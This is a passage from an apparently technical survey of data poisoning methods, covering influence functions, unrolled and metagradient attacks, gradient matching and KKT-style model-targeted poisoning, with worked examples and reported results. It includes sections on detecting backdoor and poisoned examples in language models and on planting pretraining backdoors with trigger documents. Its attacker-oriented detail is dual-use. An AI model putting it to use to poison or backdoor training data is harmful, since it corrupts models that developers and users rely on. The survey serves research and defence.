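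$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \bigl\lVert f(x_i, w) - f(x_i, w_s)\bigr\rVert^2 \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z, w) \;+\; \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w - w_s\rVert^2.$$

The middle term makes the network do worse on the deleted example. The other two terms keep its outputs and weights close to what they were. (For other losses, the Bregman divergence replaces the squared difference, so the solution is called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.) At $\epsilon = 0$, the first and last terms reach their minimum of zero at $w_s$, so the stationarity condition holds exactly, however early training stopped. The Hessian there is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus damping, and the implicit function theorem applies without approximation.

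The formula matches this problem well. For AlexNet, a convolutional network, on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the PBRF, 0.51 with those from warm-start retraining and $-0.16$ with those from retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. The deletions were random, so their effects were probably small enough that noise could hide them. This may explain why the warm-start correlations are lower than many of those Basu and colleagues found.

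Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and from the trained weights gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found a large gap between them. Basu and colleagues also found that depth harms the predictions, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship. Both groups agree that weight decay helps. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear.

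The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding mislabelled data. When Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of their MNIST training images random labels, checking the 20% with the highest scores found over 80% of the mislabelled ones. They also suggest using the PBRF for data poisoning, but this is doubtful for most attacks because the victim minimises an ordinary training loss and has no reason to keep the network close to the attacker's copy.

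In an additional experiment, they continued training two copies of the network, one with the deleted example and one without, and subtracted the results to remove the effect of training for longer. The correlation with the formula rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST. An attacker cares about this same difference, between a poisoned victim and one who trained equally long on clean data. The plain warm-start figures therefore greatly understate how well the formula works for a victim who continues training from a known network.

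### Tests on language models

Researchers who work with large language models have largely adopted this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and presented its estimates as approximations of the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) scores its estimates against the PBRF instead of the response to the reweighted training objective. This is a clean way to compare approximations, but an attacker can no longer tell from a good score what retraining would do.

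Tests of practical usefulness have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2025) tested three common methods on finding harmful training data, identifying backdoor examples and tracing outputs to the right class of data. All three did poorly, according to *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025). The explanations given were errors in the approximate inverse, uncertain convergence, and a weak link between changes in the parameters and changes in behaviour. The last of these did not come up in the work on image classifiers. It means that even a correct prediction of the weights may be little help in predicting what a language model writes.

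Vitel and Chhabra partly blame the default settings, which average the scores over all layers, so opposite effects can cancel. They found that the middle attention layers gave better estimates, and that combining ranks or votes from different layers often beat averaging. They tested whether removing low-scoring examples from noisy data improves a model, so their results support using influence scores to sort data but do not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

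Panda and colleagues report that their method, which accounts for training randomness, reliably finds poisoned examples that steer the opinions of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. The method compares gradients collected during a single training run and needs no inverse Hessian. However, finding existing poison is a defender's task, and it is easier than calculating how to make poison.

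The clearest recent test of the prediction itself is Luo and colleagues' reweighting experiment on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, doubled their weight or deleted them, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions with no known answer. The effects sometimes had the wrong sign and did not grow steadily as the weight increased. Differences in data order cannot explain the failure, because the order was fixed.

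They repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. "Helpful" examples are those that should increase refusals according to the formula, and "harmful" ones should reduce them. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the unmodified model scored 0.841, and the changes had these results:

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
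| delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| rewrite the responses to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the "helpful" examples lowered the score and doubling the "harmful" ones raised it, the reverse of the prediction. The ranking still had some use, because rewriting the selected examples did more damage than rewriting random ones. This advantage almost disappeared on another test of harmful requests, with scores of 0.334 for the "helpful" examples and 0.346 for random ones. An attacker could therefore use the formula to choose which examples to poison, but could not rely on it to predict the effect.

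These tests support the main finding of 2020, that influence estimates do not reliably predict the results of retraining, and extend it to models thousands of times larger than the early ones. They also revise it by showing that an estimate can be useful for selecting examples even when it fails to predict those results.

### When the local answer is good enough

Defenders of the method reply that damping, weight decay and fine-tuning near a known solution make the formula usable again. Each helps under particular conditions.

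Weight decay changes the victim's own training problem. If the learner in the two-weight example adds the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the only solution is $w_1 = w_2 = a/(2+\mu)$, and the formula is correct for any learning rates, provided the victim trains long enough to reach that solution. With $\mu = 0.0005$, learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and starting weights of zero, training quickly reaches $w_1 + w_2 \approx a$ with the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The difference between the weights then halves only about every 9,200 steps. After the first halving, the response of $w_1$ is still about $5/8$, compared with about $1/2$ at the solution, and a victim who stops earlier stays closer to $3/4$.

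Damping changes only the attacker's calculation, so the victim's solution is still not unique. But damping can approximate a victim who takes a limited number of steps from a known network. Vicol and colleagues show that $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ have roughly the same effect as damping of $1/(\eta K)$, so 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to damping of 0.001. The match is approximate even for a quadratic loss, and it assumes plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for every weight.

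Fine-tuning is the most promising case because many victims start from published weights that the attacker can download. The local answer should be reasonably accurate if the victim starts at or near the network where the attacker computed the gradient, trains briefly, and uses data that differ only slightly from the clean set. Infusion's single epoch of retraining met these conditions, and Koh and Liang's attack on the last layer of Inception also benefited from a convex training problem.

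A public starting point alone is not enough. The language models in Luo and colleagues' study all started from known weights, but each retraining covered the whole fine-tuning run, which was long enough for the weights to take a different path. An attacker in this position can test the poison on a few complete training runs with different random seeds, which takes far less computation than using retraining to find the gradient.

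## From 2017: differentiating through the training steps

Training is a sequence of updates, each a differentiable function of the current parameters and the data. An attacker can therefore apply the chain rule through the whole sequence to compute how the final parameters respond to the poisoning point. The result is called the unrolled gradient. It needs no stationarity condition or inverse Hessian, and it accounts for the starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops. However, it uses the parameters from every training step, so computing it can require a lot of memory.

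### The chain rule through training

Suppose that the victim uses gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, starts at $w_0$ and takes $T$ steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t, x_c), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

Let $H_t$ be the Hessian at $w_t$ and $M_t$ the matrix of mixed derivatives $\partial \nabla_w\mathcal{L}/\partial x_c$ at the same parameters. The poisoning point affects $w_{t+1}$ directly, through the gradient used in that step, and indirectly through $w_t$. Differentiating the update gives

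$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x_c} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x_c} - \eta M_t.$$

The starting weights do not depend on $x_c$, so the response is zero at first. In forward mode, the attacker updates the response alongside the parameters until training ends. The attacker does not need earlier parameters, but the response is a $p \times d$ matrix, and each step requires $d$ Hessian-vector products, one per column.

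Reverse mode avoids this matrix. It starts from the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters, $a_T = \nabla_w L(w_T)$, and works backwards:

$$a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top a_{t+1}.$$

The vector $a_t$ measures how the final validation loss would change if the parameters at step $t$ were slightly different. Each backward step takes one Hessian-vector product and one product with the mixed derivatives, regardless of the number of features. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's ordinary gradient, works the same way, but goes backward through layers instead of training steps.

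In the earlier ridge regression example, the training gradient at $x_c = 1$ is $7w - 4$, and the mixed derivative is $2w + 1$. Suppose that the victim starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after three steps, at $w = 0.556$. The minimum is at 0.571. The backward pass starts with $a_3 = 0.556 - 1 = -0.444$, and each step back multiplies this by $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$:

| Step $t$ | $w_t$ | $M_t$ | $a_{t+1}$ | Contribution to the gradient |
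|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.520 | 2.04 | −0.444 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.80 | −0.133 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.040 | 0.004 |

The contributions add up to 0.119. As a check, moving the poisoning point to 1.01 and training for three steps raises the validation loss by 0.00119. The implicit formula, evaluated at the slope reached after those three steps, 0.556, gives 0.134, which is too high for a victim that trains for only three steps. After ten steps, training has almost converged and both methods give 0.131.

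For the two-weight model in the previous section, the recursion gives the correct response of $3/4$ because the update includes the learning rates. The damped implicit formula did not give this value.

The backward pass needs the parameters in reverse order, from $w_{T-1}$ to $w_0$. For a network with 450,000 parameters, each set takes 1.8 MB, so storing the sets from 10,000 steps takes 18 GB. For BERT, with 110 million parameters, the same number of steps would take 4.4 TB.

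### Running the training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to use unrolled gradients for poisoning neural networks. To avoid storing the parameters from every training step, they used back-gradient optimisation, which Domke (2012) and Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) had developed for other bilevel problems. The attack keeps only the final parameters and undoes the training steps one by one as it accumulates the gradient. It also stops training early. Their experiments with small models on spam, malware and digits used between 60 and 200 steps.

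To undo a gradient step exactly, the attack would have to add back the gradient at the earlier parameters, which it doesn't know. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later ones:

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_t).$$

For the loss $\frac12 w^2$ and a step size of 0.1, a forward step multiplies $w$ by 0.9 and a reversal step multiplies it by 1.1. One step forward and one back therefore leave $w$ at 0.99 of its starting value, and 100 of each leave it at $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ of that value. With step size $\eta$ and curvature $h$, each pair of steps multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta^2h^2$, so the error is negligible in flat directions and large in sharply curved ones.

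The gradient may be less inaccurate than the parameters, because early steps in steep directions have little effect on the final result. In the ridge example, the reversal ends at a slope of 0.496 instead of 0, and the algorithm evaluates the second derivatives one step late, at $w_t$ instead of $w_{t-1}$. It still returns a gradient of 0.130, about 10% above the correct 0.119. In a deep network, where the curvature changes during training, the wrong parameters also give the wrong Hessians, and the resulting error is hard to predict.

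The attacker could instead solve an equation for the earlier parameters at each step. But in the example with $\frac12w^2$, exact reversal divides by 0.9 a hundred times, which magnifies rounding errors almost 38,000-fold. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, where they count even stochastic gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible. With momentum, each update adds a running average of past gradients. A program that keeps this average can subtract it to recover the previous parameters, but rounding is still a problem.

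### Results of the back-gradient attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on the Spambase emails and on 530 ransomware programs and 549 harmless applications. They trained each model on 100 examples, gave the attacker 400 more for validation, and added up to 20 poisoning points. On Spambase, two linear classifiers reached error rates of up to 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons reached 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

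Points optimised against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other. They did less damage to the network, but still a noticeable amount. Points optimised against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model might therefore do better with a simple surrogate, at least on problems this small.

The MNIST experiments used a logistic classifier for all ten digits, trained on 1,000 images. Less than 6% poisoned data almost doubled the overall error. In the attack that aimed to get 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

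The last experiment was the first attempt to poison a deep network by differentiating through all its layers. The target was a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoning points raised its error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, poisoning raised a logistic classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

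Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when the attacker controls only 1% of the data. The search may also have failed to find a good attack, since the poisoned images for the network looked the same as the originals, whereas those for the logistic classifier had visibly changed. The paper's conclusion that a small fraction of poisoned data can significantly compromise neural networks is based on the ten-neuron network, which has fewer than 600 parameters on Spambase.

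### A few steps, or only the direction of one

Two targeted attacks from 2020 avoid unrolling a whole training run. In both, the attacker slightly changes some training images, but not their labels, to try to make the victim model give one particular test image a chosen wrong label.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) starts from a partly trained network, unrolls only a few training steps, and differentiates the attacker's loss after those steps. A gradient from one network at one stage of training may not apply to the victim's network, so the attack averages gradients over many networks at different stages. The poison worked against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose training procedure the attackers could not see.

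The short unrolling misses most of the slow movement in flat directions, as does a Neumann series of only a few terms. Averaging over many networks makes the poison less specific to any one of them, but it does not recover this long-term effect.

Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* (2020), needs no unrolling. For a single small training step with gradient $g(x_c)$, the attacker's loss $L$ changes as follows:

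$$L\bigl(w - \eta\,g(x_c)\bigr) \approx L(w) - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w)^\top g(x_c).$$

The attacker's loss is lowest when the network gives the test image the wrong label. To lower it, the attack adjusts the poison images so that their training gradient points as closely as possible in the same direction as the gradient of this loss. Ordinary training on the poisoned images then also pushes the network towards the mistake. The attack uses a network already trained on clean data, so it does not have to retrain after each change to the images. Geiping and colleagues reported the first successful attack of this kind on modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection.

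Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested gradient matching more closely. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to make networks misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. The attacker could alter 1% of the training data. They tested each attack on eight networks trained from different random weights. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 528 attacks (58.67%) worked every time and 157 (17.44%) worked less than 40% of the time.

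To predict which images would be hard to attack, they trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each network classified an image correctly during training. Images that the networks consistently got right were harder to attack. For some target classes, the attack's average success rate on these images fell to 47%, compared with 94% on images that the clean networks often got wrong.

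Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should concentrate on the hardest targets. This makes sense when the attacker needs one particular image misclassified, because the average over targets may overstate the chance of success. An attacker who can choose among many images would pick an easy one, so the average then understates the threat. In all these tests, the attacker knew the clean training data, the network architecture and the training procedure.

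### Saving some states and recomputing the rest

Engstrom and colleagues returned to unrolling the full training run. They call the resulting gradient a metagradient and compute it with an algorithm named REPLAY. Ordinary automatic differentiation records every elementary operation of training, which takes terabytes even for MNIST. Storing only the state after each training step takes much less memory, but still too much for large models. REPLAY stores a few of these states and recomputes the others as needed during the backward pass.

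The simplest version of the idea is to save every second state. This halves the storage, and recomputing the missing states takes half a training run. REPLAY goes further by dividing the training run repeatedly:

1. Train the model and save the state at the start of each of $k$ equal segments.
2. Go to the last segment, rerun it from its saved state, and divide it into $k$ shorter segments in the same way.
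3. Continue until $k$ consecutive states are in memory, and carry the gradient back through them.
4. Delete these states and move on to the segment before.

This requires storing about $k\log_k T$ states and computing the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, plus the backward pass. With 1,024 steps and $k = 2$, the program stores about 20 states and computes 11 runs. With $k = 32$, it stores about 64 states but computes only three runs. For a model the size of BERT, 64 sets of parameters take 28 GB, compared with 450 GB for all 1,024. The reruns must reproduce the original training exactly, so the program has to fix the order of the data and every other random choice.

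REPLAY uses the exact earlier parameters, whereas the back-gradient attack approximates them. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion parameters, but to choose training data rather than to poison it. Each backward step has to differentiate an ordinary gradient calculation, and doing so takes two to three times as many operations as the ordinary backward pass. The software that speeds up normal training doesn't yet support this.

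### Why an exact gradient can be useless

With standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help the search. Negative curvature may be one cause. In a direction of negative curvature, the recursion's factor $1 - \eta h$ is greater than 1, so the backward vector grows at each step. If it grows by 10% a step for 1,000 steps, it becomes about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ times as large, more than the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold.

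A finite gradient can also mislead the attacker. Suppose that the outcome of training depends on the data through the function $f(z) = z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$. An attacker who wants to increase $f$ should increase $z$, because $f$ rises at a rate of about 1 over distances much longer than one period of the sine term. The derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000z)$, correctly gives the local slope, but that slope varies between −9 and 11 and is negative at almost half of all points.

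Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its gradients change slowly enough to guide a search. To test for this, they pick a random change to the training data and train three times: on the original data, with the change, and with twice the change. If $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the resulting parameters, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i |\theta_{2,i} - \theta_{0,i}|\;\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{1,i} - \theta_{0,i})\;\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{2,i} - \theta_{1,i})}{\sum_i |\theta_{2,i} - \theta_{0,i}|}.$$

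A score of 1 means every parameter continued in the same direction when the change doubled. Suppose one parameter moves up by 0.3 and then by another 0.2, while a second moves up by 0.2 and then down by 0.1. Their net movements are 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6 \approx 0.67$.

They trained a ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, varying its width, the scale of its final output and the batch size. They also moved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, from after each nonlinear function to before it. The position of the normalisation and the scale of the final output were crucial to the score. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones, and gradient ascent on the training images raised their validation loss much more effectively.

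The score measures only one random direction at one point, so it does not guarantee smoothness everywhere. It predicted the attack's success well in these experiments, but Engstrom and colleagues still had to find suitable training procedures by trial and error.

### From 92% to 78%

Their poisoning attack used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could alter 1,000 training images, or 2.5%, as long as each pixel value stayed within the valid range. At each attack step, they trained a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data, computed the metagradient on part of the validation set, and moved the poison in the direction of the metagradient's sign.

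Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered it by less than one percentage point. That attack chooses bad parameters first, then looks for poisoning data that make the training gradient zero at those parameters. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that the poison consist of valid images. That requirement is sensible for a real image classifier, but the results don't show how the attacks would compare on data without such limits.

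A loss of 14 points from 2.5% poisoned data is large for an attack on overall accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues note that it was hard for earlier attacks to cause a loss greater than the share of data altered. The result also makes the failed attack on the convolutional network in 2017 weaker evidence that deep networks resist poisoning. The two experiments differ in data, network and amount of poison, but a better search can evidently do substantial damage to a deep network trained from scratch.

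The attacker, however, had much more control than someone who supplies a few photographs to a public collection. The altered images did not have to look natural, and the method can also optimise labels, as probabilities over the ten classes. The attacker also knew the clean training data and could train the network many times.

The victim in the main experiment also used the metasmooth training procedure, which an attacker can't normally impose, so Engstrom and colleagues tested the same poison on the corresponding standard network, trained without the changes that made training smoother. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop in the main experiment. An attacker can therefore use a smooth surrogate to attack a victim whose own gradients would be useless. The test covered one data set and a closely related network, and the result might be weaker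 for a very different architecture.

### Costs and assumptions compared

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the computing resources needed for implicit and unrolled gradients. In the table below, $p$ is the number of parameters, $m$ is the total number of features the attacker optimises across all poisoning points, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of the Hessian. $T$ is the number of unrolled steps, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number needed to reach the minimum. The last row adds REPLAY. The entries show how the requirements grow, not exact amounts.

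| Method | Time | Memory | Requires stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| implicit, Hessian inverted | $p^3$ | $p^2$ | yes |
| implicit, conjugate gradients | $(T_{\text{full}} + \sqrt{\kappa})\,p$ | $m + p$ | yes |
| unrolled, forward mode | $mTp$ | $mp$ | no |
| unrolled, reverse mode with all states stored | $Tp$ | $m + Tp$ | no |
| unrolled, reverse mode with REPLAY | $Tp\,(1+\log_k T)$ | $m + pk\log_k T$ | no |

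Forward mode is impractical for poisoning because the attacker optimises so many features. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues moved 350 MNIST images at once in one experiment, so $m = 274{,}400$. The network had 25,393 parameters and trained for 700 steps. Storing the parameters from every step takes about 71 MB, while the response matrix for forward mode would take about 28 GB.

Computing the implicit gradient with conjugate gradients needs the least memory, but it requires training to reach a minimum. Unrolling can save time if the attacker stops after fewer steps, but the gradient may be less accurate. If the victim trains for much longer than the attacker assumed, the gradient describes a different training run. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, the number of unrolled steps equalled the number of steps in the final test, so early stopping did not cause this error.

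An unrolled gradient is exact for one training run, with known starting weights, data order and learning rate. The attacker rarely knows all of these, and the poison may work only on the run used to compute it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore started their deep networks from new random weights each time they updated the poison, as Engstrom and colleagues did later. MetaPoison uses many networks for the same reason.

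### Regularisation chosen under attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used unrolled gradients to study how well regularisation protects a learner. Xiao and colleagues had kept the strength of the regularisation penalty fixed when they attacked the lasso and ridge regression. A real learner might notice that the model performs badly on trusted data and choose a stronger penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore let the learner tune the penalty on clean validation data while the attacker adjusts the poisoned points, as in their 2020 paper.

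They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Each training set contained 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%. The trusted validation set had 500 or 1,000 images. They compared four ways of setting the penalty for logistic regression:

- Without a penalty, the test error rose sharply under attack.
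- A penalty chosen by cross-validation on clean data, and then kept fixed, also left the model vulnerable.
- A very strong fixed penalty limited the damage, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack.
- A penalty learned on the trusted data kept the clean error low, and the error rose only moderately under attack.

The learned penalty grew as the share of poisoned data increased, then levelled off. Penalties on squared weights and on absolute weights gave similar protection. Regularisation made an even bigger difference in the neural networks, where the tests did not include the cross-validated option. When each layer had its own penalty, those for the later layers usually grew faster at first, which suggests that the attack affected these layers more.

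The evidence supports tuning the penalty on trusted data instead of fixing it in advance, and it makes Xiao and colleagues' results look too pessimistic for learners who can do this. The protection depends on the trusted data being clean, so ordinary cross-validation on a poisoned training set would not provide it. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker in these tests also knew the trusted data and could use it to find better poison.

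The size of the benefit is less certain. Both sides used local searches, so a stronger attack on the regularised model may exist. Engstrom and colleagues later showed how much a better search can change a network's apparent robustness, but they did not test a learner that adjusts its penalty in response to the attack.

### Poisoning language models without gradients

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoning during pretraining, when a large language model learns from a vast collection of text. It found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly the same as the models and their training data grew.

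They wrote these documents to a fixed recipe that paired a trigger phrase with the behaviour they wanted the model to learn, and did not optimise them with implicit or unrolled gradients. Such a backdoor is probably easier to plant than a general loss of accuracy, because the clean data contain few or no examples of the trigger to counteract the poison.

The experiments don't show whether optimised documents would work in smaller numbers or without a trigger. An attacker using REPLAY to find out would need as much computation as several pretraining runs for each gradient, and would then have to turn the result into readable text.

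## From 2018: using the optimality condition as a constraint

An attacker who uses an implicit or unrolled gradient starts from some poisoning data and computes how the trained parameters change with it. The stationarity condition also lets the attacker work in reverse, by choosing the parameters the victim should end up with, substituting them into the condition, and solving for the poisoning data.

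In the earlier one-parameter ridge regression with clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, suppose the attacker wants a slope of zero. With a poisoning point at $x_c$ labelled $-1$, the optimality condition is $(6 + x_c^2)\,w - (5 - x_c) = 0$. Setting $w = 0$ gives $x_c = 5$, so the attacker needs only one point and can find it without inverting a Hessian or training a model.

If $x_c$ has to stay between $-3$ and $3$, the attacker can't bring the slope to 0 with one point, and the best they can do is 0.13. Two points at 2.5 are enough, because at $w = 0$ the clean data contribute $-5$ to the training gradient and each poisoning point adds its $x_c$, so any positions that sum to 5 make the gradient zero.

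### Choosing the model first

Mei and Zhu's attacker also had a target model, but searched for the data with the implicit gradient and retrained after every edit. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wanted to avoid this loop, which was slow and sometimes stopped at poor local optima. Their KKT attack splits the bilevel problem into two steps:

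1. Find "decoy" parameters, which have a high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well.
2. Find poisoning points that make the training gradient zero at the decoy parameters.

The decoy has to fit the clean data because the attacker adds only a few points. If the decoy's loss on the clean data were too high, some other model would have a lower loss on the combined data, and the learner would pick that one. To find decoys, Koh and colleagues take test examples on which the clean model has a high loss, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data, and train a new model on the result. The flipped labels tend to agree with the clean model's mistakes, so the new model reinforces those mistakes without losing much accuracy on the training data. The attacker generates several decoys and keeps the one that leads to the most damage.

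In the second step the target parameters $w_{\text{t}}$ are fixed, so the gradient of the clean data is a constant vector $G$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\; \tfrac12\Bigl\lVert G + \sum_{c=1}^{m} \nabla_w \ell(x_c, y_c; w_{\text{t}})\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ includes the regularisation term. A minimum of zero means that the stationarity condition holds at the target. For a linear SVM the problem is easy. A point with a positive hinge loss contributes $-y_c x_c$ to the gradient, which is linear in $x_c$, so the problem is convex as long as the attacker keeps every point inside the margin or on the wrong side of it.

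For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that any model an attacker can produce with a set of poisoning points can also be produced with copies of just two points, one per class, without increasing the total number. The proof requires the permitted inputs of each class to form a convex set, and it allows fractional copies. The attacker therefore optimises the positions of two points and tries several ways of dividing the copies between them.

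### Adding one point at a time

The KKT attack requires the number of poisoning points in advance and doesn't guarantee that the victim ends up near the target. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems for convex learners. Its attack trains a model on the current data, looks for the possible example whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model, adds that example, and repeats.

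In the ridge example with a target slope of zero, labels of $-1$ and positions limited to between $-3$ and $3$, the clean slope is 0.833. The attack first adds a point at 3, which lowers the slope to 0.133. A second point at 3 overshoots to $-0.042$, and a third, at $-3$, raises the slope to 0.061. The attack then keeps alternating between the two ends, giving slopes of $-0.024$, $0.039$ and $-0.017$. The slope approaches zero without reaching it, whereas two points at 2.5 would have made it exactly zero. The advantage of adding points one at a time is that the attacker can stop whenever the model is close enough.

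The convergence proof treats the poisoning points as examples that a learner meets one by one. The learner's regret is the extra loss it suffers on them compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. If the learner retrains on everything seen so far, its regret over $T$ examples grows only like $\log T$, provided the loss is convex and Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded) and the regulariser is strongly convex. The attack picks each example to make the gap between the learner's loss and the target's as large as possible. If that gap stayed large, the regret would grow in proportion to $T$, so the gap must shrink.

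Suya and colleagues measure the gap by the largest amount $\epsilon$ by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. After at most $T$ steps, the attack reaches

$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(w_{\text{t}}) - L(w_{\text{clean}})}{\gamma\, T},$$

where $\alpha(T)$ is the regret, $L$ is the loss on the clean data and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. This shrinks like $(\log T)/T$. A target that fits the clean data well has a smaller numerator, which supports the way Koh and colleagues choose their decoys.

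They also derived a lower bound on the number of points that any attacker needs. Compare the target with some rival model. If the rival has a lower loss on the clean data, the poisoning points have to make up the difference, and each point can only contribute so much. In the ridge example, a rival slope $w > 0$ has an advantage of $5w - 3w^2$ over the target on the clean data and the penalty. A poisoning point between $-3$ and $3$ can offset at most $3w + 4.5w^2$ of it. The attacker therefore needs at least

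$$\frac{5w - 3w^2}{3w + 4.5w^2} = \frac{5 - 3w}{3 + 4.5w}$$

points. The ratio is largest for rivals close to zero, where it approaches $5/3$. One point is too few, and two are enough, as before.

The experiments used linear SVMs and logistic regression on three data sets. In the Adult census data, the attacker wanted the model to classify every member of a chosen group of low earners as a high earner. The other goals were high overall errors on MNIST 1s and 7s and on the dog and fish photographs from Koh and Liang's attack. Both attacks had the same targets and the same number of points. The last two columns give the accuracy after poisoning, measured on the chosen group for Adult and on the whole test set otherwise:

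| Victim and goal | Clean training examples | Points added | Lower bound | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Adult, first group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| logistic, Adult, second group | 15,682 | 1,630 | – | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| SVM, MNIST, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM, dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
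| logistic, dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 181 | – | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The KKT attack fails on logistic regression because the gradient of the logistic loss is not linear in the poisoning point, so the attack's second step is no longer convex. On SVMs the two attacks perform more similarly, and on MNIST the KKT attack did slightly better. The lower bound applies to the model that the new attack produced. For the Adult group, it shows that no attacker could have produced that model with many fewer points, but for the photographs, an attack might need only half as many.

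These attackers could choose any features and labels, and some added a lot of data. The MNIST attack, for example, added almost half as many points as there were clean examples. It also retrained the model after adding each point, although adding two copies of each point at a time roughly halved the running time and barely reduced the attack's success.

### Which models an attacker can reach

Some targets are impractical because they require too many poisoning points. In the ridge example, a poisoning point with label $-1$ contributes $x_c(w_{\text{t}}x_c + 1)$ to the gradient at the target. For a target slope of $-0.5$, the maximum contribution is $0.5$, at $x_c = 1$. The clean data and the penalty contribute $-8$, so the attacker needs 16 points. An attacker who can also choose the response needs only one, for example at $x_c = 1$ with a response of $-8.5$.

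Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when poisoning can reach a target for a range of models. In least-squares regression with no limits on the features and responses, any share of poison above zero can produce any target, while in logistic regression the share must reach a threshold.

To derive it, take the dot product of the stationarity condition with the target weights $w$. An example with $t = y\,w^\top x$ then contributes

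$$-\frac{t}{1 + e^t}.$$

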